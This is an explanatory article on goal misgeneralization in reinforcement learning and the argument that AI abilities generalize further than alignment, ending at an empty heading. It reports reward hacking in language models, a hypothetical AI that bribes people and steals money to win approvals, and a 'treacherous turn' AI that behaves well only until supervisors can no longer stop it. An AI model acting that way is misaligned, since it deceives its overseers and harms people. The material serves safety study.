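# States only a more capable AI can reach, and the goal distinctions that earlier training never tested

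## Why an agent's ability decides what its training can teach

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Everything outside the agent is its environment. The method has long been used in games and robotics, and according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it is now the basis of language models that reason. Most machine learning programs learn from data that people collected beforehand, such as photographs of cats, but a reinforcement learning agent learns from situations that its own actions bring about. What it can learn therefore depends partly on how it already behaves.

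A weak agent may never reach the situations where the goal its designers want and some other goal would lead to different behaviour. Training then can't favour one goal over the other.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, gives the standard description of reinforcement learning. At each time step *t*, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, S<sub>t</sub>, and picks an action, A<sub>t</sub>. One step later it receives a reward, R<sub>t+1</sub>, which is a single number, and enters a new state, S<sub>t+1</sub>. The agent's policy, usually written π, is its rule for picking an action in each state. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

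The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also go home to recharge. The robot earns 1 point for each can and loses 3 if its battery runs flat. Searching on a high charge sometimes leaves the battery low, while waiting never does. If the robot starts out charged and always waits, its battery will never be low, so its training will provide no evidence about what to do in that state. Suppose instead that the robot always searches when charged and always recharges when low, and that one search in ten leaves the battery low. It will then spend one step in eleven in the low state. If it searches only a tenth of the time when charged and otherwise waits, that drops to about one step in a hundred.

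A policy's visitation of a state is how often the policy is in that state. On-policy data are training data that the current policy produces through its own behaviour. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that these terms also fit language models, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Each token becomes part of the next state, so a small change in one choice can lead to very different text later. Nie (2026) concludes in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* that reinforcement learning "modifies behavior where the current model actually visits".

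An agent still acts in a state it has never visited, because a neural network produces an output for any input. No feedback has directly shaped that output, so it depends on what the network learned in other states and on the learning method's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to pick one solution among many that fit the data equally well.

### Incompetence and the wrong goal

An agent in an unfamiliar state can fail by acting incompetently or by competently pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both failures in a single agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape in the correct order. The order changed between episodes. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of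 the map. When they instead replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoided the obstacles skilfully but followed the new partner and collected repeated penalties. It kept following even though it could observe its past reward.

Getting stuck is a capability failure because the agent no longer does anything competent. Following the wrong guide is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation because that goal did well in training. The agent that followed the wrong guide scored much worse, well below zero, while an agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this task.

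Shah and colleagues count a system as having a goal if its behaviour performs some task well, whether or not it has a desire or any internal representation of the goal. They speak of goal misgeneralization only if the system could carry out the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would bring the ability out. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give a more mathematical test. They compare how well two models explain the path an agent took. The first is a model of agents that each pursue some reward, and the second is a model of devices that react to their surroundings by fixed rules. If the reward is low and the first model explains the path better, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. They tried this test on paths they had constructed on a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path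 leading straight to the target's former location was goal-directed, and a probability of 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after a change of starting point.

Greater ability also affects the two failures differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what its actions will lead to and one that scores the predicted outcomes. Better predictions should help the agent make fewer mistakes. But if the scoring part is systematically wrong, better predictions make the agent more effective at reaching outcomes that nobody wanted.

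### The coin at the end of the level

The basic demonstration of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. After training on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, the agent reached the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

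The reward was correct throughout, since the agent was rewarded only for getting coins. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every level the agent had seen, and it happened to learn to go right. The researchers also tested another possible unintended goal, "go to the wall", by making the end wall passable. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far, which favours "go right".

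When training doesn't distinguish between two goals, the method's inductive bias determines which one the agent learns. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's results. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found the same failure. Their original agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, so it had collected coins only by bumping into them on its way. They then trained agents with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of each level. These agents went to the coin wherever it was, including in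 parts of the level where it had never appeared during training.

Both results date from 2022 and concern small networks playing an arcade game. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples give little information about how common it is. Later work has looked for fixes that depend less on a designer noticing the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two ways of training agents on generated grid worlds. Training for the best average result across random levels produced goal misgeneralization. Methods that focus on regret, the gap between the agent's reward in a level and the best policy's reward there, were more robust, though they did not always reach the policy they were designed to find. This makes sense because a rare level with the coin elsewhere barely affects the average, but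 an agent that ignores the coin has a large regret in that level.

Even so, some level has to put the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end. CoinRun's designers knew this was possible and could write a program to generate such levels. Shah and colleagues regard knowing which variations matter as the core difficulty in general, because designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind before they release a system. They point out that researchers in image recognition have often failed to do so. One program for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture.

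Another advantage of the repair was that the agent needed no new ability to benefit from it. A coin in the middle of a level lies on the way to the end, so an agent that could finish the old levels was certain to come near it.

### States that only a more able agent reaches

A distinguishing state is one in which the intended goal and a rival goal call for different actions, although both have earned the same reward in the states visited so far. In CoinRun, an example is a state with the coin behind the agent and open ground ahead. The designers could build that state themselves. The problem is harder when a distinguishing state arises only through the agent's own competence and the agent is not yet competent enough to reach it. Its training data then contain no such state, however long it trains at that level of ability. If the agent later improves, it will bring about these states itself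 and act on whichever goal its earlier training happened to leave.

Researchers call this kind of change an agent-induced distribution shift. One occurs in Tree Gridworld, a simulated forest where an agent runs short of trees only once it is good at chopping them down. Ngo and colleagues note that further training does not end such shifts, because the states an agent meets keep changing as its policy changes. Further training may still correct the agent, and how soon it does so matters most if the agent's ability grows fast. The alignment researcher Nate Soares predicts such growth in a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities generalize far but its alignment does not.

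A state can be out of reach for several reasons, and they do not all go away in the same manner.

An agent may not reach a state in training because it lacks the skill. Suppose a child is learning to swim in the sea, and her parents praise every extra metre. They want her to swim as far as is safe, but she may have learned the simpler aim of swimming as far as she can. While she can manage only ten metres, both aims keep her in the shallows and earn the same praise, so her parents have no occasion to correct her. Gains in skill can abruptly change how often an agent reaches a state. If a task takes ten correct moves in a row, an agent that gets each move right 10% of the time will succeed about once in ten billion attempts, while one that gets each right 90% of the time will succeed in about a third of them. Similarly, *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026)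 reports that reinforcement learning for language-model agents mostly samples and refines behaviour that the model already supported before this training, which limits the discovery of new ways to succeed. However, the paper's method of having the model write out a strategy before it acts helped on tasks that the original model failed even after many attempts.

An agent may also have the skill but lack the tools or the permission. A new bookkeeper, for example, records payments but cannot approve them. A bookkeeper who wants the firm to prosper and one who wants access to its money might keep equally careful ledgers for years, and the owner would find out which one she had hired only after giving the bookkeeper authority to sign. The can-collecting robot has a similar restriction. Its designers left recharging off the list of actions for a high battery, because recharging then would always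 be foolish. Training therefore never scores that choice, and if engineers added it later, the robot's record would contain nothing about it. But designers decide when to make such a change, so they can plan new training or tests around it.

The last possibility is that the agent cannot yet represent the difference that matters. Suppose a small boy picks a toy lorry as a birthday present for his grandmother. He may want to give people what they like, or what he likes. Until he grasps that her tastes differ from his own, both aims lead him to choose the same present. He is there for her birthday every year, but the state that would separate the two aims remains out of reach because he cannot yet connect her disappointment with the distinction. Similarly, if the robot registers both a half-full battery and a nearly flat one as "low", it has to follow the same rule in both cases, and reward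 earned in one changes what it does in the other.

These categories overlap in borderline cases. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats the telescope as an extra input to Galle's decisions, so in this case a tool supplied the missing information. In another of the paper's examples, a drone sends its laser measurements to a human operator. The operator has all the same data as the drone but lacks a way to represent what the data show, and so cannot make out the shapes of the objects around the drone.

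An AI system can also overcome all of these obstacles together. Shah and colleagues imagine one that writes changes to software, which human programmers approve by clicking a "merge" button. The designers want useful changes, but the system has learned to get people to click the button. As long as writing useful code is the best way to get clicks, the two goals produce the same work, so every approval the system earns is consistent with either goal. In the story, the system has internet access, becomes an expert programmer, and learns from its reading that it is a neural network under human supervision. It can then break into other computers, steal money and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible in its details, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

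## How on-policy training leaves a goal distinction untested

An agent's training contains no evidence about a distinguishing state that the agent never enters, and very little about one that it enters once in a million attempts. We can calculate how little using a standard result in reinforcement learning.

### The reward lost by following a rival goal

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, define the visitation of a state *s* under a policy π as

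d<sub>π</sub>(s) = (1 − γ) Σ<sub>t≥0</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> Pr(s<sub>t</sub> = s)

Pr(s<sub>t</sub> = s) is the chance that an agent following π is in state *s* at time step *t*. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. If γ is 0.99, a visit at step 100 counts a little over a third as much as a visit at the start. The factor 1 − γ makes the visitations of all states add up to 1, so each is a share of the agent's time.

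The result also needs a measure of how good an action is. The value V<sub>π</sub>(s) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from state *s* onwards if it follows π. Q<sub>π</sub>(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action *a* in *s* and then follows π. The difference, A<sub>π</sub>(s, a) = Q<sub>π</sub>(s, a) − V<sub>π</sub>(s), is the action's advantage. It is positive if the action is better than what π does on average in that state, and negative if it is worse.

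Now take a second policy, ρ, and let J stand for the total reward that a policy can expect from the start of an episode. Kakade and Langford proved the performance difference lemma, which in the notation of Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, comes to

J(ρ) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ<sub>s</sub> d<sub>ρ</sub>(s) Σ<sub>a</sub> ρ(a|s) A<sub>π</sub>(s, a)

where ρ(a|s) is the probability that ρ picks action *a* in state *s*. To prove it, one follows an agent that uses ρ and works out, at every step, what it gains or loses by taking ρ's action once and then going back to π. These gains and losses add up to the whole difference between the two policies.

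The lemma holds for any two policies, including two bad ones. Let π be the policy of a weak agent that has learned the intended goal, and ρ the policy of an equally weak agent that has learned the rival goal. The two pick their actions with the same probabilities in every state except the distinguishing ones. Where they act alike, the advantages average out to zero, because a policy has no advantage over itself. Only the distinguishing states, D, remain in the sum:

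J(π) − J(ρ) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ<sub>s in D</sub> d<sub>ρ</sub>(s) L(s)

L(s) is the reward lost by making the rival's choice in state *s*, measured by the designers' correct standard. If the visitation of every distinguishing state is zero, the two policies earn the same reward, however large L(s) is in those states. The agent with the intended goal would not reach them either, since the two agents act alike until they first enter such a state.

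Visitation limits what the agent learns in the same way. Many training methods estimate the policy gradient, the direction of change that raises expected reward fastest. Kakade and Langford give it as Σ<sub>s,a</sub> d<sub>π</sub>(s) ∇π(a|s) Q<sub>π</sub>(s, a), where ∇π(a|s) describes how a small change in the network affects the probability of action a in state s. Each state's contribution is multiplied by its visitation, d<sub>π</sub>(s), so a state that the agent never enters adds nothing to the gradient.

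Kakade and Langford point out that the gain from a small change to a policy comes from the states the policy already visits, but how far the policy falls short of the best one depends on the states the best policy would visit. Sandhu and Parr call the resulting difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem. To improve a policy safely, a learning program needs accurate values in the states the next policy will enter, but its data come from the current policy. Even if its values are perfectly accurate in the current policy's states, an update can make the agent worse.

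The usual remedy is to change the policy a little at a time, so that the next policy enters much the same states as the last. But Sandhu and Parr calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.99, guaranteeing steady improvement would require changing the policy by less than 0.25% in any state. Two widely used algorithms, TRPO and PPO, make changes at least 20 times too large to guarantee this. Their work concerns errors in predicted reward, not goals, but an agent that moves beyond its data in this way also moves beyond whatever evidence it had about its goal.

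### A state behind twenty steps

Suppose a distinguishing state lies behind 20 steps. The agent passes each step with probability *p*, and a failure at any step ends the episode. Its chance of reaching the state in an episode is p<sup>20</sup>.

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of arriving in an episode | Expected arrivals in 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million | 0.1 |
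| 0.6 | about 1 in 27,000 | 4 |
| 0.7 | about 1 in 1,250 | 80 |
| 0.8 | about 1 in 87 | 1,150 |
| 0.9 | about 1 in 8 | 12,000 |
| 0.99 | about 4 in 5 | 82,000 |

At *p* = 0.5, the odds are about ten to one that 100,000 episodes of training will not include a single visit. If the intended action would earn one point in the distinguishing state and the rival's action none, the rival goal lowers the agent's expected reward by about a millionth of a point per episode. Training for ten times as many episodes at this level of skill would bring the expected number of visits to one, while raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 would multiply the expected number by 38 with no extra episodes.

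By the same arithmetic, a skilled agent with *p* = 0.9 enters the state in about one episode in eight, and it loses a point each time it acts on the rival goal there. The example therefore supports both the worry and a reply to it. A goal can go untested the whole time an agent is weak and then be tested thousands of times in a short period, provided that training is still going on.

To be corrected, the agent must also try the intended action once it arrives. An agent that always takes the rival's action learns to expect the lower reward and has nothing to compare it with. If it tries the intended action on one visit in a hundred, it will see the better result about 120 times in 100,000 episodes at *p* = 0.9, but probably never at *p* = 0.6.

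If the only reward lay beyond the twentieth step, an agent with *p* = 0.5 would almost never receive any, so it would have nothing to learn from. Kakade and Langford describe a similar problem in a chain of 50 states with the goal at one end, where two of the three available actions lead away from the goal. An agent that picks actions at random needs about 10<sup>15</sup> steps to reach the goal, and until it does, any sensible estimate of the policy gradient is zero. The agent in the 20-step example therefore has to gain its skill from other rewards, such as a small reward for each step passed or rewards for practising other tasks. Those rewards would be the same under both goals, so the agent can become much more able without its training favouring the intended goal.

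The change in this example is unusually smooth and steep because all the steps are equally difficult. If 19 of them were easy and one was hard, arrivals would rise in proportion to the agent's skill at the hard one. If a locked door blocked the way and the agent suddenly learned to open it, arrivals would jump from none to many.

Greater skill can also make an agent visit fewer kinds of state. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained an agent in a T-shaped maze, where a green or purple signal at the start showed which of two goals held the reward. The agent learned one short path for green and another for purple. It could then forget the signal, because its location revealed which path it was on. When they added ice in the middle of the maze that made the agent slide from one path to the other, it could no longer choose the right goal. Early in training, a wandering agent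 would often have been on the "wrong" path for its signal and would have needed to remember the colour. Once the agent kept to its two short paths, it stopped encountering those situations. *Breaking Habits* (2025) classes this as a failure to generalize to other paths within the same environment, as opposed to a new environment.

Kakade and Langford found an extreme case with only two states. The agent began by spending 20% of its time in the first state, but learned to favour the second. The first state's share fell as low as one in ten million before the agent discovered that this state was worth visiting. As an agent becomes more skilled, it can reach more distant states, but it may stop collecting evidence about the ones it used to pass through.

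### Rewards that fit the same evidence

Researchers have studied a closely related problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program watches an agent and tries to infer its reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each outcome. More than one reward function always fits the agent's behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell gave a partial account of this ambiguity in 2000, and in 2016 Amin and Singh considered how an observer could reduce it by watching the agent in several environments.

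*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much ambiguity about a reward function remains under several kinds of evidence. The paper calls a reward function partially identifiable if even unlimited data narrow it down only to a set of candidates. When the evidence is the path taken by an optimal agent, the reward in states the agent does not visit can be anything that doesn't make a detour into them worthwhile, since the agent would then have gone there.

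Suppose that the observer instead learns the exact total reward of every path possible from the start. This is closer to what training provides, and far more generous. Skalse and colleagues prove that this information still places no constraint on the rewards of unreachable transitions (moves between states that no possible path includes). The same is true when people say which whole paths they prefer, a common way of training language models. Some ambiguity also remains about the rewards of reachable transitions, but it never changes which policy is best.

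Ambiguity does no harm as long as all the remaining candidates recommend the same behaviour in the situations where the agent will act, but it becomes a problem when those situations change. Skalse and colleagues consider a program that learns a reward function in one environment and uses it in another. If the two environments have very different reachable states, nothing can be guaranteed about the result, and the learned reward function will depend mostly on the inductive bias of the method. They also prove that the learned reward can be essentially unconstrained in the new environment after a much smaller change, where the same actions have different effects in enough states. This stronger result relies on rewards that can depend on which state an action happens to lead to.

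These theorems assume unlimited data, but a weak agent has a limited training budget. With enough episodes, even an agent with *p* = 0.5 would reach the state behind 20 steps thousands of times, so only the limited budget puts that state out of reach. But even unlimited data would not include a state that the agent lacks permission to enter.

### What settles the choice

Training still produces one network, so something other than reward must determine which of the equally rewarded goals it learns. Besides inductive bias, Shah and colleagues mention random effects such as the network's initial settings. Several experiments suggest how these factors affect the outcome.

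Which goal a network learns can depend on the features of the target that it picks up most easily, and these may not be the ones a person would notice. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, and it then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Most of the first 100 also preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. The network received each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that each agent had arbitrarily settled on one channel to detect its target. This explained a little over half of the variation in one of their comparisons, so other factors must also have affected the agents'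 choices.

Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and a cross influenced the agents more than any other feature. Both experiments used image-processing networks and small mazes, so they are weak evidence that such agents favour colour or shape in general. Which feature matters most seems to depend on details of the images and the network that few designers would think to check.

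Chance can change which goal an agent learns, even when the training design stays the same. Ramanauskas and Şimşek varied only the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values and the mazes it trains in. Some agents preferred red lines to green ones, and others preferred green. They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A team that trained only a handful of agents would probably have missed it.

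The same thing happens in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, so solving the problem and always choosing A earned the same reward. They then tested the models on questions with the correct answer in a random position. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) chose A 99% of the time and got only 26% of answers right, about what guessing would achieve. The same model got 67% right after training with shuffled answers.

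This was not simply a loss of mathematical ability, because one slightly larger Qwen2.5 model could reason its way to the correct answer and then select a wrong option, usually A. A second language model acting as judge identified this pattern in 66% of the responses, while a stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, identified it in 19%. The habit could also affect questions unrelated to mathematics. Given a choice between a harmful act and honest work, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose the harmful act in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B, so it had evidently learned to prefer the option's position rather than harm.

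The largest Qwen2.5 models mostly went on solving the problems under the same reward, possibly because they could already carry out the intended solution. However, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 82% correct to 31%, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine how susceptible a model is. The strength of the habit and when it appeared also varied between runs that differed only in random seed.

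Simplicity might also influence which goal a network learns. A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, gives a geometric argument using a network with three parameters. If a goal fixes one parameter, the networks that pursue it form a surface, and if it fixes two, they form only a line. Training should be more likely to hit the surface, and so to find the goal that fixes fewer parameters. "Go to the end of the level" would then be more likely to be learned than "pick up the coin and go to the end". The post offers this as a guess and reports no experiment. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. This seems plausible, since once an early habit earns full reward, there is little reward left to gain from learning another.

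A language model's starting point also matters a great deal. Before reinforcement learning begins, pretraining has already taught the model to predict huge amounts of text. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, among the solutions that earn high reward, on-policy reinforcement learning tends to pick one close to the original model, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a network to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and accepted any even digit as the label for an even one, so many different labellings would have been perfect. Reinforcement learning kept the network closer to its previous behaviour than training on an arbitrary set of correct labels did.

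This happens because the model learns from its own outputs. Training makes some of these more likely and others less likely, so an answer the model would almost never give has little chance of being reinforced. Many developers also add an explicit penalty for diverging from the original model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the resulting objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from that model. If β is zero, the objective does not depend on the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty, so the preference they found came from the learning process itself.

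Closeness to the original model favours the intended goal only if that model already leaned towards it. The penalty also has almost no direct effect on responses to situations that never come up in training, because the divergence is an average over the outputs that the new policy produces. It can still preserve good behaviour in those situations by limiting how much the network changes overall, but it does not measure whether that behaviour has been preserved.

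### Behaviour where there has been no feedback

The performance difference lemma concerns how much reward two policies earn. It does not imply that an agent's behaviour in unvisited states is arbitrary. The behaviour would be nearly arbitrary if the agent stored its policy as a table with a separate entry for each state, because training would leave the unvisited entries at their initial values. But a neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so what it learns in one state affects what it does in others.

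Brown and Young's agents show that the result can be quite orderly. Each agent had learned to reach the goal in mazes that held a single goal and no distracting objects, so its training did not constrain how it should choose between two unfamiliar objects. Yet the researchers could fit a score to each object for each agent and use the scores to predict its choices. For pairs left out of the fitting, they correctly predicted the more frequent choice about 90% of the time. An orderly preference need not be the intended one, but designers can study it before the agent reaches a new state.

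A model can also generalize the way its designers intended. Ngo and colleagues mention InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. They suggest that a network may be able to represent "follow instructions" more simply than "follow instructions in English". If so, a bias towards simplicity would help the network carry the intended goal into new situations, although in CoinRun the same bias may have favoured the wrong goal.

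An agent may also have learned a lot about states it has never entered. A language model, for example, may have been trained on text about embezzlement without ever having had access to a bank account. An agent that plans can also predict what its actions would lead to. PlaNet, an agent described by Ngo and colleagues, predicts the states and rewards that would follow from different sequences of actions, then refines the promising sequences. Such an agent could recognize a distinguishing state well before it had the skill to reach it. But it learned to predict reward from the states it had visited, so even if it can predict that an action would empty a bank account, its estimate of the reward for doing so is still an extrapolation.

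Finally, an agent's goal may be vague in a new state rather than wrong. Several of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents moved through the maze as competently as before but showed no preference between the red line and the yellow gem. Shah and colleagues found an intermediate case in a grid world where an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. They trained one agent only on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. In longer episodes, after the monsters were gone, it kept collecting more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it still collected some apples. Its goal was somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters".

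This experiment also shows that an agent can fail to learn a distinction even after visiting states that reveal it. During training, the agent received reward for eating apples but never for picking up shields. However, an agent that always preferred shields did well enough in short episodes that the difference had little effect.

Designers can tell a vague goal from a wrong one by scoring the agent on both candidate goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this with a simulated mouse that was supposed to find cheese but might have learned to run to the corner where the cheese usually lay. In levels with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse got a separate score, never used in training, for reaching the corner. Where the mouse did badly at finding cheese, it tended to do well at reaching the corner, so it had kept its skill and was using it for the wrong goal.

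## The case that ability outgrows the goal

Some researchers expect AI systems to fail as the simulated mouse did, but with far worse results, once the systems become more capable than the people who train them. They argue that such a system will gain options its training never covered, and that its abilities will carry over to these new situations better than its alignment, the match between its goals and those its designers intended.

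### One goal and a longer list of options

Arbital's *Context disaster*, an undated page from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains the argument with a deliberately simple story. Programmers train an AI to make people smile. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by performing its tasks well, and everyone is happy with it. As it becomes more able, it could also stretch people's mouths with steel fingers, give them heroin, or turn galaxies into molecular smiley faces. Its goal has not changed, but the most effective way to achieve it would now be catastrophic.

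The Arbital page replies to what the philosopher John Danaher called the "safety test objection", that engineers can test an AI in a restricted environment and release it only if it behaves well. The page compares such testing to drawing balls from one barrel to predict what is in another. The draws may be informative if the barrels are alike, but they provide no statistical guarantee about the second barrel.

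To make the idea more precise, Arbital uses two measures of an outcome. V is how good the outcome is by human values, with 0 as the value of never running the AI at all, and U is the AI's own measure of success. At an early time *t* the AI can choose from a narrow set of policies, Π<sub>1</sub>, and at a later time *u* from a wider set, Π<sub>2</sub>. Let π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> be the policies in each set that the AI expects to score highest on U. Arbital's name for the problem is "more options, more problems", and it occurs when

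E<sub>Q,t</sub>[V | π<sub>1</sub>] > 0

E<sub>P,t</sub>[V | π<sub>1</sub>] > 0

E<sub>P,u</sub>[V | π<sub>2</sub>] < 0

E stands for an expected value, Q for the programmers' beliefs and P for the AI's. At time *t*, both the programmers and the AI expect the AI's best policy to benefit people. At time *u*, the AI expects its best policy to leave people worse off than if nobody had ever switched the AI on.

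Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the AI always picks the policy that produces the most smiles:

| Policy | Smiles (U) | Value to people (V) | When the AI can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do its tasks badly | 100 | −1 | from the start |
| Do its tasks well | 1,000 | +10 | from the start |
| Stretch people's mouths with steel fingers | 5,000 | −50 | later |
| Give people heroin | 50,000 | −1,000 | later |

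At first the AI does its tasks well, which is also what people want. Once it can do all four things, it gives people heroin. Teaching it more about people would not help, because the last inequality already uses the AI's own estimate of V. It correctly predicts people would hate the result, but its goal isn't to maximize V.

The inequalities define the problem but don't show that it will occur. Arbital's main reason for expecting it is "Goodhart's Curse". If U is an imperfect copy of V, the policy with the highest U is likely to have a U higher than its V, and this gap grows with the number of policies. For example, if each policy's V and the error in its U are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the policy with the highest U out of ten will have a U of about 2.2 and a V of about 1.1, on average. With a million policies, the figures are about 6.9 and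 3.4. The larger search roughly triples the overestimate, but it also roughly triples the true value of the chosen policy.

A wider choice of policies therefore leads to harm only if the highest-scoring ones do damage, as giving people heroin does, or if most of the unfamiliar ones are harmful to begin with. Arbital predicts damage because the highest scores tend to come from strange, extreme policies. For example, the easiest way to make something that counts as a smile probably doesn't involve a happy person. This is plausible for an AI that pushes a simple measure as far as it can, but less so for one that pursues many things in moderation.

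### Good behaviour as a strategy

The AI in the table does its tasks well at first because that is its best way to get smiles. In a "treacherous turn", a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the AI instead behaves well because it expects people to stop it if it doesn't. This happens in Arbital's version of the smiles story. The AI discovers that it can get smiles by tickling people, and the programmers change its goal to rule that out. Later it works out that heroin would produce far more of what it is after, but that the programmers would change its goal again if it tried to give people heroin. So it waits until nobody can stop it.

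In symbols, the second inequality becomes E<sub>P,t</sub>[V | π<sub>1</sub>] < 0. The programmers still expect a good outcome, but the AI already knows that its plan ends badly for them. Everything it does before then may be excellent. On the Arbital page, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, compares such an AI to a con man who will have the chance to steal ten billion dollars on Wednesday. You learn nothing about his honesty by asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday, because an honest person would hand them over too.

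Supervision can thus hide the difference between two goals. An AI that is able to give people heroin would normally do so if its goal were to maximize smiles, but not if it had the intended goal. If it expects its supervisors to step in, however, it would leave the heroin alone under either goal, and the difference would appear only once supervision no longer worked. An AI with less foresight would reveal its goal at the first opportunity, when the programmers could still correct it.

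Arbital also describes how an AI with more computing power might begin to consider very strange hypotheses, such as that the universe is so vast that a tiny chance of affecting all of it outweighs every ordinary concern. The AI could then fail without having new options or deceiving anyone. It would make decisions the same way as before, but none of its earlier thoughts would have exposed the flaw in how it makes them.

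### Why beliefs get more correction than goals

So far the argument is only that an AI's situation changes as it becomes more able. That doesn't explain why its skills should cope with the change any better than its goal does. Yudkowsky gave an explanation in *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. *AGI Ruin* lists his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone.

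In point 12 of the list, Yudkowsky argues that operating at a higher level of intelligence is a drastic change of conditions. The AI gains new options in the world and probably even more new ways of thinking. Problems may then appear that never showed up at lower levels, or that an early patch had suppressed. Developers cannot solve this by training the AI in conditions where it could kill them, because a misaligned AI would do so before they could mark its answer as wrong.

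In point 21, Yudkowsky distinguishes skills from goals. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he writes. An AI that overestimates the strength of steel will build bridges that bend. But if its beliefs about steel are correct and it builds sound bridges only to win its engineers' approval, the bridges will stand as well as if it cared about safety, and nothing about steel will push it towards caring. Yudkowsky concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

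During training, an agent with a wrong goal loses reward in any distinguishing state it enters, and that loss pushes against the goal. Yudkowsky's claim is about goals that do well on the cases in training and badly on a wider range, so the asymmetry is greatest in states that training has not covered. There, an agent can still learn from its failed predictions by observing what happens, but to learn that its goal is wrong, it needs somebody to judge the outcome and tell it.

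Human raters also make regular, predictable errors, according to MIRI's list, so an AI that learned their ratings perfectly would learn the errors too. Developers can look for these errors and improve the ratings, but their method of finding errors will have blind spots of its own. Faulty instruments can similarly mislead an AI that designs bridges, though it can check one instrument against another and against the bridge.

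Simplicity may also favour ability. The same few general rules for forming accurate beliefs and making plans apply almost everywhere. Supporters of the view doubt that any equally short rule captures what people want. If they are right, a learning method that prefers simple solutions would find something close to general intelligence before something close to the intended goal. This argument is weaker for an AI that already understands people well, because making their wishes its goal may take only a short addition to its knowledge. Beren Millidge goes beyond this objection and argues that values generalise further than ability does.

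### A sharp left turn

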